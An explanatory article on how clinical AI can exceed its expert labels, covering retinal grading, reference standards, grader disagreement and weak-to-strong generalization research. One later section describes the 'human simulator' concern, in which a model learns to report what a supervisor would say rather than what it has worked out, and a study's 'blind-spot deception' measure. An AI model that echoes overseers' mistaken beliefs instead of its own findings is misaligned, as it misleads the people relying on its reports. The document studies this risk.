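# How clinical AI has tried to exceed its expert labels, and what went wrong

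## Expert labels in clinical AI, and what it means to exceed them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates something about a patient, such as whether a retinal photograph shows disease or whether chest pain comes from a blocked artery. Most of it is built with supervised learning. Developers gather past cases, attach an answer, called a label, to each, and adjust a model until its predictions come close to the labels. For many tasks, the label is a physician's opinion. Physicians disagree with one another and make mistakes, so a model that matched its labels perfectly would repeat those mistakes on far more patients than any one physician sees. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that are more accurate than the people who labeled the data. It is hard to show that such a model has succeeded, because the same kind of opinion is often used to grade it.

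### Training a model and scoring it

Work on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes, illustrates the procedure. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a neural network on more than 1.6 million photographs of the back of the eye, each with a human grade on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. For each photograph, the network produced a confidence between 0 and 1 for every grade. Training repeatedly compared these numbers with the human grade and adjusted the network's parameters slightly to narrow the gap. The team used a separate set of 3,737 photographs to choose settings such as image resolution, and scored the network on a third set used in neither step.

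Scoring requires its own set of answers, called the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, defines it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. Clinicians, laboratories and regulators determine which method that is through their opinion and practice, and the FDA accepts that this standard can be wrong for a noticeable share of patients. Krause and colleagues used the grade that three retina specialists agreed on after discussion. For "moderate or worse" retinopathy, the 1,813 gradable test photographs divide as follows.

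| | Panel: moderate or worse | Panel: none or mild |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the image | 204 | 123 |
| Model did not flag it | 6 | 1,480 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, here 204 of 210, or 97.1%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 1,480 of 1,603, or 92.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here 204 of 327, or 62.4%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half the photographs had shown moderate or worse disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a positive predictive value of about 93%.

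Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, which is the confidence level at which developers choose to have the model flag disease. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The retinal model's AUROC was 0.986.

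### Where labels come from

The cheapest label is one reader's opinion. Each of the three retina specialists, working alone, caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases the panel finally graded as moderate or worse, though they almost never raised a false alarm. A majority vote of the same three caught 88.1%. Voting can reduce errors because the majority is wrong only when at least two readers are. If three readers each err independently on 10% of cases, two or more err together on only 2.8%.

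Adjudication, in which experts discuss a case they disagree on until they settle on one answer, takes longer than a majority vote but corrects some of its errors. In the retinal study, it found 25 cases of moderate or worse disease that the majority had missed, including 22 that the majority had graded as free of retinopathy. But the three specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three overlooked a lesion, the reference standard still recorded the eye as healthy. Their individual scores are also probably a little too high, because each specialist was graded against a standard they had helped set.

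Individual readers and panels all work from the same image, so a test that adds information the image lacks can expose mistakes that no panel would find. In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked ten thoracic radiologists to read 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients whose lung cancer pathologists had confirmed and 50 from people with a normal CT scan. The most experienced reader found 70.2% of the cancers, a majority vote of seven readers found 68.8%, and consensus meetings of two and three experts found 62.2% and 60.4%. Enlarging the voting panel from three to nine readers raised sensitivity only from 65.3% to 68.0%. Specificity was 94.2% for the most experienced reader and 100% for the panel of seven. Voting removed the false alarms because they varied from reader to reader, but it didn't recover the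 missed cancers because readers tended to miss the same ones. Eight of the 50 tumors were not visible on the X-ray.

The slowest source of labels is the patient's later history. An outcome label, such as a cancer diagnosis or a death, does not depend on how anyone read the original image. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problems with outcome labels to the gap between what clinicians care about and what the database records. The measurement may be faulty, or the outcome may reflect the patient's treatment as much as the disease. Some labels are also selective, existing only for patients whom a clinician chose to test or treat.

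It is often impossible to tell which source the developers of marketed products used. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public summaries of 98 computer-assisted detection and triage devices that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. They found no explanation of how the developer had established the right answers for 56 devices, while 27 cited expert determination and seven cited biopsy. Published research looks somewhat better. Half of the 186 cancer-imaging studies in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* used a definitive standard such as tissue analysis or follow-up, although only five explained their choice of standard.

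### Why agreement with the labels cannot show improvement

Suppose a grader mislabels 10 of 100 images, and all 100 labels become the reference standard. A perfect model would score 90% because it disagrees with the grader on those 10 images, while an exact copy of the grader would score 100%.

For a yes-or-no label, a model's score against the grader's labels on 100 images is 100 − M − G + 2B, where M is the number of images the model gets wrong, G the number the grader gets wrong, and B the number both get wrong. When a model stops making a mistake that it shared with the grader, M and B each fall by one, so the score drops by a point. If the grader gets 10 images wrong, a model that is truly right on 95 images can score 95 if the grader shares all five of its errors, or 85 if the grader shares none.

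Testing a model on new images labeled by the same grader reduces the problem but does not remove it. The model cannot predict the grader's random errors on new images, so those errors only limit how high it can score. Systematic errors, however, recur on the same kind of case, so a model can learn them, repeat them on new images and be scored as correct each time.

No statistical technique can show from agreement alone whether a new test is better or worse than the method it is compared with. The FDA guidance points out that the two will agree poorly in either case, and the numbers will look the same. It therefore recommends that developers without a proper reference standard report "percent agreement" instead of using the terms sensitivity and specificity. The FDA also advises against sending only the disagreements to a better judge and revising the results, because nobody then checks the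 cases where the model and the labels agreed but were both wrong. If the judge is a true reference standard, checking the disagreements can show whether the model or the labels are right more often, but not by how much.

Huh and colleagues measured the distortion directly. Judged against pathology and CT, a commercial detection model was right on 91.0% of the X-rays and a second group of ten radiologists on 80.3%, a lead of 10.7 points. Judged against five standards built from the expert readings, the model's lead shrank to between 1.1 and 5.4 points. Its specificity fell from 100% to between 82.1% and 90.0%, because any cancer it found that the experts had missed now counted as a false alarm. The study was small, and its healthy controls had no abnormal findings on CT, which made the test easier than normal clinical practice, so the absolute figures deserve little weight. The drop in the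 model's lead is stronger evidence, because only the reference standard changed while the images and readings stayed the same.

### Two ways to exceed the labels

One way to exceed expert labels is to answer the same question as the experts but average out their mistakes. If a hundred nearly identical photographs each have a 90% chance of carrying the right label, a model that cannot tell them apart does best by giving them all the same answer. That answer is right every time, even though about ten of the labels are wrong. With enough data, random errors average out this way, but systematic errors do not. Krause and colleagues found that specks of dust and flaws in the camera lens produced the same false signs on many images. A network trained on enough labels that mistake these artifacts for disease could learn to make the same mistake. In 39 cases, an artifact explained why a majority of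 three general ophthalmologists differed from the specialist panel, and in 33 of those the ophthalmologists had given the more severe grade.

Some questions can only be settled by expert judgment. The retinopathy scale defines a grade by what is visible in the eye, so no later test will uncover the true grade of a borderline photograph. The specialists found that the scale's written definitions left gray areas, and they resolved these by agreeing on narrower definitions. Exceeding the experts on such a task means applying their own definitions more consistently than they do.

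The other way is to drop the experts' question and train the model on a different target, such as a biopsy result or survival. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for it in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (2023), a talk on joint work with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. He argued that medical AI has adopted human labels wholesale, with retinopathy grading as a leading example, and that a model built on them automates human judgment and spreads its errors at scale. He told a radiology meeting that year that "machine learning should do better than humans, not just copy them," in a keynote reported by Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*.

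A model trained on emergency physicians' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack would learn the physicians' habits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Health Data Platforms*, describe a model that instead predicts whether a test will find a blocked coronary artery. Among tested patients, the results supported the model's ranking, with 1.6% of tests positive in the group it ranked lowest and 52.0% in the group it ranked highest. Physicians were testing many people who almost certainly had no blockage, yet they tested only 38.3% of patients in the top tenth of predicted risk.

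The obvious objection is that physicians may have left those patients untested for good reasons that were visible at the bedside but absent from the data. These patients have no test results that could settle the matter, and 98 to 99% of visits ended without a test, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for indirect evidence. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% of untested patients had an adverse cardiac event within 30 days, well above the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for testing. They also compared patients across emergency shifts, some of which test more than others for reasons unrelated to the patients. High-risk patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were 32% less likely to die over the following year, while the shift made no detectable difference for patients as a whole. This evidence is a serious answer to the objection, though the comparison depends on the shifts being otherwise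 alike.

The project took more than eight years, much of it spent obtaining and cleaning the data, and Obermeyer concedes that outcome data are hard to acquire for diverse populations. He and Mullainathan disclose that they co-founded and hold equity in Dandelion Health, which leases access to clinical data for building AI products.

### The weak-to-strong problem

AI safety researchers face a more general form of the same difficulty. People train AI systems partly by judging their answers. Once a system is more capable than its judges at some task, it is a strong student learning from the labels of a weak supervisor. The student might become more accurate than its supervisor, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gave this result its name. Or the student might learn to reproduce the supervisor's beliefs, including its errors, and nobody could tell which had happened from the supervisor's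 labels alone. Either outcome is possible in theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor under certain assumptions, but warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit their mistakes.

Medicine is a test of this problem because the correct answer sometimes becomes known later. A radiologist labels a scan today, and a biopsy next month or a death record five years later shows whether the label was right. Researchers can then score both the radiologist and the model against an answer that neither supplied. The parallel is imperfect because many clinical models learn one narrow task, whereas the strong student model that worries safety researchers brings broad knowledge of its own to the labels. Later answers are also available for only some patients.

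How much a result proves depends on how the researchers obtained it. In a controlled experiment, they hold back the true labels and train on worse ones, so they can measure any gain exactly. But they also choose the errors, and real physicians may make different ones. Studies of past records, scored against biopsies or deaths, can show that a model outperforms physicians on patients whose true condition was eventually confirmed, but they provide much less evidence about other patients. Audits of finished models look for label leakage, meaning inputs that give the answer away and would be missing or useless in practice. These audits can discredit an apparent success, but they don't provide a valid result to replace it. Evaluations in working hospitals catch failures that the original data hid, including models that predict a proxy such as cost accurately but predict illness poorly.

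Finding out whether a device makes patients healthier takes a randomized trial, and few devices have been tested in one. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they could link 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and three to any evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

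## Controlled experiments: when a model can beat the labels it learned from

In controlled experiments, researchers add errors to a set of labels, train a model on them, and score it against the correct labels. These experiments show that a model can easily be more accurate than very bad labels. How much more accurate it is depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the model can learn to predict the errors.

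### Random errors on handwritten digits

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, before turning to retinal photographs. They gave each training label a fixed chance of changing to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so the network could not average away the noise by seeing the same image with different labels. They trained a small network on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others with correct labels.

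When trained on clean labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits. It misread 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In both cases, its error rate was far lower than that of the labels it learned from.

This is because the wrong labels were spread evenly across the other digits. When 80% of labels are wrong, an image of a 3 has a 20% chance of being labeled 3 and an 8.9% chance of being labeled as any other particular digit. Across thousands of similar images, the right label is still the most common by more than two to one. The labels become useless only when 90% are wrong, because all ten digits are then equally likely.

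Guan and colleagues also calculated how much a noisy label is worth. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true answer. A clean label for ten equally common digits carries ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A label that is right 20% of the time carries

ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) = 2.3026 − 0.3219 − 1.9363 ≈ 0.044 nats.

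By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels are equivalent to 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,148 clean ones. This was close to the experimental result, where about 1,000 clean labels performed similarly. More labels can therefore make up for random error. It takes about 52 noisy labels to match one clean label when 80% are wrong, and about 4.5 by the same formula when 50% are wrong.

The calculation depends on the errors being random. If someone swapped digits in fixed pairs, writing 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8, every label would be wrong. The labels would still carry the full 2.30 nats of information, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. But a network trained only on these labels would learn the swap and misread every digit. Human mistakes fall somewhere between random errors and a fixed swap. A person reading untidy digits will confuse a 4 with a 9 far more often than with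 a 0.

### Why more data cures only random error

Suppose that of 1,000 retinal photographs, 700 show healthy eyes, 200 show large lesions and 100 show small ones. A careless grader mislabels a random 10% of the photographs. A biased grader labels every healthy eye and large lesion correctly but calls every small lesion healthy. Both graders label 900 photographs correctly.

A model trained on these labels can tell the three kinds of photograph apart and answers with the most common label for each kind. The table shows the chance that the model learns the wrong answer for small lesions. The table also includes an intermediate grader who misses 60% of small lesions.

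| Small-lesion photographs in training | Careless grader (10% wrong at random) | Grader who misses 60% | Biased grader (misses all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 75% | 100% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 98% | 100% |

The model gets all 1,000 photographs right if it trains on enough of the careless grader's labels. It stays at 900 with the biased grader's labels, however many it trains on, and misses a third of the diseased eyes. More data makes the model less accurate when the labels come from the intermediate grader. Once a grader is wrong on more than half of some recognizable kind of case, extra examples only make the model more certain to learn the wrong answer for it.

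A model that already knows something about the subject might avoid this problem. The rule "there is a large lesion" fits all of the biased grader's labels, while "there is a lesion" fits 90% of them. A model starting from nothing will end up with the rule that fits better. But a model that can already recognize lesions of any size may learn "there is a lesion" first, because that takes little adjustment. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, describes this in Bayesian terms: the data are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule, but the student starts with a higher prior on the true one.

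### A weak model supervising a strong one

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can beat the labels it learned from in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (released in 2023, published at a machine learning conference in 2024). They used language models from the GPT-4 family that had already been trained on large amounts of text. This earlier training took about ten million times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest.

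For each task, the team trained a small model on true labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. This was the weak supervisor. They then trained a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

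PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the true labels, which is its ceiling, has a PGR of 1. In one of the team's image experiments, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. A mediocre model can still have a high PGR if its ceiling is low. A less capable student in the same experiment had a PGR of about 58% but was only 60.7% accurate, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

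The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. Results were poorest in reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to the problem that worries safety researchers.

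Ordinary training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, mistakes included. To counter this, the team added a "confidence loss," which mixes the student's own answer into the training target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student assigns it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.2. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student's answer mostly stays the same. The team raised α gradually from zero so that the student learned the task from the labels before its own predictions were given more weight. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it had little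 effect or did slight harm.

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average benefit was too small to rule out chance. This is roughly what the OpenAI results predict for models of that size.

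The confidence loss would need changes before use on most medical data. The OpenAI team set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes," which suited the datasets they had balanced. Disease is usually much rarer than that, as it was in the retinal test set of Krause and colleagues. The OpenAI team reports poor results from related methods when one answer was far more common than the other.

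The students also showed signs of learning their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they repeat some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the weak labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. But the team needed true labels to find that moment, which a developer with only weak labels does not have.

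### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In those experiments, the supervisor's mistakes were the ones a small language model happened to make. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* varies the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same, which makes it the most direct test of the difference between random and systematic error.

The team began with a case in which the student could copy its supervisor exactly. They ran science questions through a language model and recorded the long list of numbers, or features, it produced for each one. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first few features. The student was the same type of classifier but used all of them, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did by ignoring the extra features. The team trained supervisors on 10,000 examples, reaching accuracies from about 58% to 85%, and used each supervisor to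 label 13,000 more examples.

The students barely improved on these supervisors, even though they had more information and could have learned a better rule. Training rewarded them for matching their supervisors' labels, so they mostly learned their supervisors' rules.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with new ones, made by flipping true labels at random until they were as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on the new labels became far more accurate than those labels. The number of wrong labels, the examples and the type of student were unchanged. The only difference was that the question no longer helped predict whether its label was wrong.

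A third version combined random and systematic errors. The team took labels from a supervisor that used 300 features and was about 80% accurate, then flipped some of them at random. Students trained on these labels roughly matched the original supervisor's accuracy but did not exceed it, because training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. If the same holds for clinical labels, a model trained on labels from many radiologists could avoid the mistakes they make when tired but still miss what they were all taught to overlook.

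The appendix also reports tests of several error patterns on ordinary language tasks, again at equal label accuracy. The mistakes fell on the longest questions (much as the biased grader's fell on small lesions), the shortest questions, or the questions that were hardest or easiest for a well-trained strong model. PGR varied widely between these patterns. Students learned mistakes that followed question length much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. These experiments were preliminary and covered only a few datasets, but they show that label accuracy alone does not reliably predict what a model will learn.

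In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, worded as a person saying they think the answer is "correct" or "incorrect" and asking for the model's opinion. The researchers then trained the student on the same weak labels as before, so it could predict every label from the added sentence alone.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original questions | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer added |
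|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With ordinary training, the improvement vanished. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit was small and varied widely across tasks. The student's abilities and the mistakes in the labels were the same as before, so the improvement must have vanished because the supervisor's answer was so easy to find. Few real datasets include the label so openly, but medical records can come close, since a clinician's order for a test or drug often reveals the suspected diagnosis.

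This result also limits what we can conclude about a method from its PGR. The confidence loss seemed to solve most of the problem when its PGR was 0.8 and almost none of it when its PGR was 0.046. A developer without true labels would have had no score with which to tell these cases apart.

### What theory adds

Mathematical work since then has tried to explain when a student can beat its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways this can happen in simple models. The student can correct for a supervisor that fitted its own training data too closely. It can have built-in tendencies that suit the true answer better than the supervisor's do. It can also learn the easy parts of a task from the supervisor and supply the hard parts from its earlier training. The third corresponds to the model that already recognizes lesions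 of any size.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on the improvement. For classification tasks, and with C a positive constant,

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D,

where D measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's. If D is zero, the student is exactly as good as its supervisor. To do much better it must disagree, but training on the supervisor's labels works by reducing disagreement. The objective therefore limits the gain it can produce. The formula is symmetrical, so disagreement makes improvement possible without making it likely. A student that differs greatly from its supervisor could just as well be much worse.

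Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A student that closely copies a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated too. This matters in medicine because doctors often act on a probability, for instance by ordering a test when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

Misleading patterns in the data can also keep a student from improving on its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data in which most cases follow such a pattern and a minority break it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model may learn to rely on the water rather than the bird. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough of the supervisor's labels always beats the supervisor if both learned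 from data with the same share of minority cases. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In the simplest case, the added error grows with the square of the difference, so a gap of 30 percentage points adds nine times as much error as a gap of 10.

Experiments on four image datasets supported the theory. Surprisingly, when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced the improvement. This is probably because the supervisor labels minority cases badly, so a student that sees more of them receives more bad labels. Liu and colleagues mention that this could occur with medical labels skewed toward certain patient groups or imaging devices. For example, if a supervisor trained where portable scanners are rare labels images for a hospital that uses them constantly, collecting more of that hospital's images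 would not necessarily help. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, without anyone having to identify the minority cases.

Another proposed solution is to have the strong model correct the weak labels before learning from them. The model sees a set of examples with the supervisor's answers and writes new answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under its assumptions, both this method and direct training on biased labels leave some error that no amount of data removes. The paper also describes a procedure that would reach the right answer by using the strong model's original data and the weak labels together. The procedure is idealized and may not be practical for real tasks, but it shows that the information needed to do better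 can exist even when current methods fail to use it.

A student can also make mistakes that it did not inherit from its supervisor. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, counted the cases in which the supervisor was unsure and the student was confidently wrong. They call this "blind-spot deception," although the measure does not test for any intent to deceive. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. They were more common where the student's confidence varied more widely (a rank correlation of 0.929). The evidence comes from only eight combinations, all using one family of models, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. It is still a reason for caution about methods such as the confidence loss, which strengthen the student's existing predictions.

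### How the experiments differ from the real problem

The OpenAI team lists two main ways in which its experiments may be too optimistic. One is that future models may be much better at imitating people than the students were at imitating small models. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this danger in 2022. A model that learns from human answers could learn to report what it has worked out itself, or it could become what they called a "human simulator" and predict what a human would say. The two give the same answer when the human is right, but only the simulator matches the label when the human is wrong, so training favors the simulator.

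Similarly, a model reading chest X-rays could learn either to detect tumors or to predict what a radiologist would write in the report. The two would give different answers only where the radiologist was wrong, and in those cases the labels would favor predicting the report.

The experiments mostly avoided this danger, partly by luck. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls this surprising and suggests that large models may find it hard to fit the errors of small ones. The weak labels trained the students to imitate their supervisors, but the students' earlier training on text was not designed to teach them to imitate small models. Today's language models, by contrast, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including human mistakes. The test that added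 the supervisor's answer to the question shows how badly a student can do when imitation is easy, but nobody knows how close a highly capable model with human supervisors would come to that result.

The other difference is that the students' training data may already have contained the answers. Questions like those in the language tasks appear in online forums and textbooks, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the student had already learned from human explanations. A model that surpasses human experts would have to draw on knowledge that no human wrote down. The image experiment partly addresses this, because its students had learned from pictures without labels and still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap. But people already sort everyday objects into categories well, so the experiment does not show that a student could go beyond human knowledge.

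A third limitation is that the wrong labels in the digit and weak-to-strong experiments came from small models or deliberate corruption, not from people. The OpenAI team notes that researchers can easily choose errors that a model will recover from, such as random noise, and that the structure of human errors is what matters for the real problem. The team suggests having people label material outside their expertise as a next step.

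## Studies with several experts per case: modeling disagreement

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the correct labels because they introduced the errors themselves. Clinical datasets rarely include correct labels, but they often include several experts' opinions on the same case. The differences between those opinions contain information about which experts make mistakes and on which cases.

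Some of the best data on expert disagreement come from retinal grading. Guan and colleagues report that two experts grading the same photograph on the five-step retinopathy scale chose different grades 44.6% of the time, and that an expert who graded the same photograph again later changed the grade 29.3% of the time. This rough comparison suggests that about two-thirds of the disagreement between experts reflects each expert's own inconsistency. The rest reflects lasting differences between experts, such as where each one draws the line between mild and moderate disease.

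That line matters because patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors' grades fell on both sides of the line for more than 20% of the images in a large retinal dataset.

### What a vote can fix

Suppose three graders are each right on 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If the three graders instead make mistakes on the same 20% of cases, the majority is right on only 80%, the same as a single grader.

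Real graders fall in between. The middle column of this table shows what happens if every grader gets the same 10% of cases wrong and makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring their accuracy down to 80%.

| Graders voting | All errors independent | Half of each grader's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
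| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 80% |

With half the errors shared, no number of graders can push accuracy past 90%.

The three retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues seem to have missed cases independently of one another. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would catch 86.7% of moderate or worse cases, given how many each specialist caught alone. The actual figure was 88.1%. But the panel never discussed photographs on which all three had agreed, so these figures could not reveal a shared blind spot.

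### Estimating each grader's reliability

A majority vote gives every grader the same weight, even if one is far more accurate than the others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each grader's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their data came from anaesthetists who had used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

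Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model behind the method. Each case has one true class, which nobody observes. Each grader has an error matrix, a table that gives the probability of every possible answer for each true class. The method has to estimate the true classes and the error matrices together, and it does so by alternating between two steps:

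1. Take a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and calculate how often each grader departs from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case, giving more weight to the graders who now look more reliable.

The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose 30% of eyes are diseased. Grader A is right on 95% of both diseased and healthy eyes. Graders B and C each catch 60% of diseased eyes and are right on 80% of healthy ones. A calls an eye diseased, while B and C call it healthy. The two explanations compare as follows:

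diseased: 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0456

healthy: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0224

The probability of disease is 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.0224), or 67%, so the method sides with A against the majority.

Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the graders' errors are independent given the true class. Suppose B and C trained at the same clinic, where both learned to ignore small lesions. They would agree on every small lesion, and A would disagree with them. The algorithm would then raise its estimate of B and C's reliability and lower its estimate of A's, making the result worse than if it had ignored reliability.

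The method also needs an assumption to tell the two labels apart, because the same ratings fit equally well if "diseased" and "healthy" trade places and every grader is usually wrong. The software by Pullin and colleagues avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that graders are right about 60% of the time. That is reasonable for most medical tasks, but it comes from outside the ratings.

### One output per doctor

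Guan and colleagues took the idea further by having a neural network learn each doctor's habits from the photographs. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded the 126,522 training photographs, though most had graded only a small fraction of them. The network had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and a 31st for all the others combined, and these outputs shared the rest of the network. Training on a photograph adjusted the outputs only for the doctors who had graded it.

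Giving the network an output for each doctor helps because a photograph's label depends partly on who graded it. If a strict doctor grades a borderline eye as moderate and a lenient one grades a similar eye as mild, a network trained on average grades is trained on conflicting labels for similar images. A network with separate outputs can model the conflict as a difference between the doctors.

To grade a new photograph, the network predicts the grade each of the 31 doctors would give and averages the predictions. The team then improved on the plain average by learning a weight for each doctor's output. For each training photograph, they combined the predicted grades of the doctors who had *not* graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the photograph's actual grades. An output gained weight if it was accurate or if its mistakes differed from those of the others.

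The team tested each version on 3,547 photographs that a panel of three retina specialists had adjudicated.

| Training method | Error on the five-step grade | Error on "moderate or worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Labels re-estimated from grader reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |

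The second row uses a later relative of the Dawid–Skene method, which barely helped, probably because it corrects labels by comparing grades and most photographs had only a few. The doctor outputs could use every photograph that a doctor had graded. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further benefit; the error was 20.63%.

Modeling the doctors removed about one in seven errors on the five-step grade, but a smaller share on the yes-or-no question that decides whether a patient sees a specialist. The simpler step of training on all five grades instead of a yes-or-no label had already reduced the error on that question by more, from 11.27% to 9.92%.

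The improvement is unlikely to come from copying the test panel's habits, because the team removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test images. However, the experiment compares networks only with one another, so it does not show that the best network was more accurate than the doctors who labeled its data. The method is also limited because the weights are trained to predict other doctors' opinions. If all 54 doctors overlook the same sign of disease, no weighting of their predicted opinions will recover it.

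### A small set of better labels

Krause and colleagues obtained better labels (adjudicated grades) for the few photographs they used to choose the network's settings, which made up 0.22% of the development data. The training photographs had grades that took less work to obtain. Like the network with an output per doctor, theirs kept different sources of labels separate, with one output for grades from the screening program and another for grades from ophthalmologists.

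Image resolution shows why better labels help. The earliest sign of retinopathy is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. It could occupy a single pixel or less in the 299-pixel-wide images of an earlier model, but covered about seven pixels at a width of 779. Higher resolution raised the AUROC for detecting mild or worse disease by less than 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against their adjudicated grades. Doctors often miss microaneurysms, which accounted for 36% of the cases where a majority of three general ophthalmologists disagreed with the panel. Finding these lesions does little to improve a model's score if the reference standard omits them, so a developer relying on majority votes would have seen little reason to use larger images.

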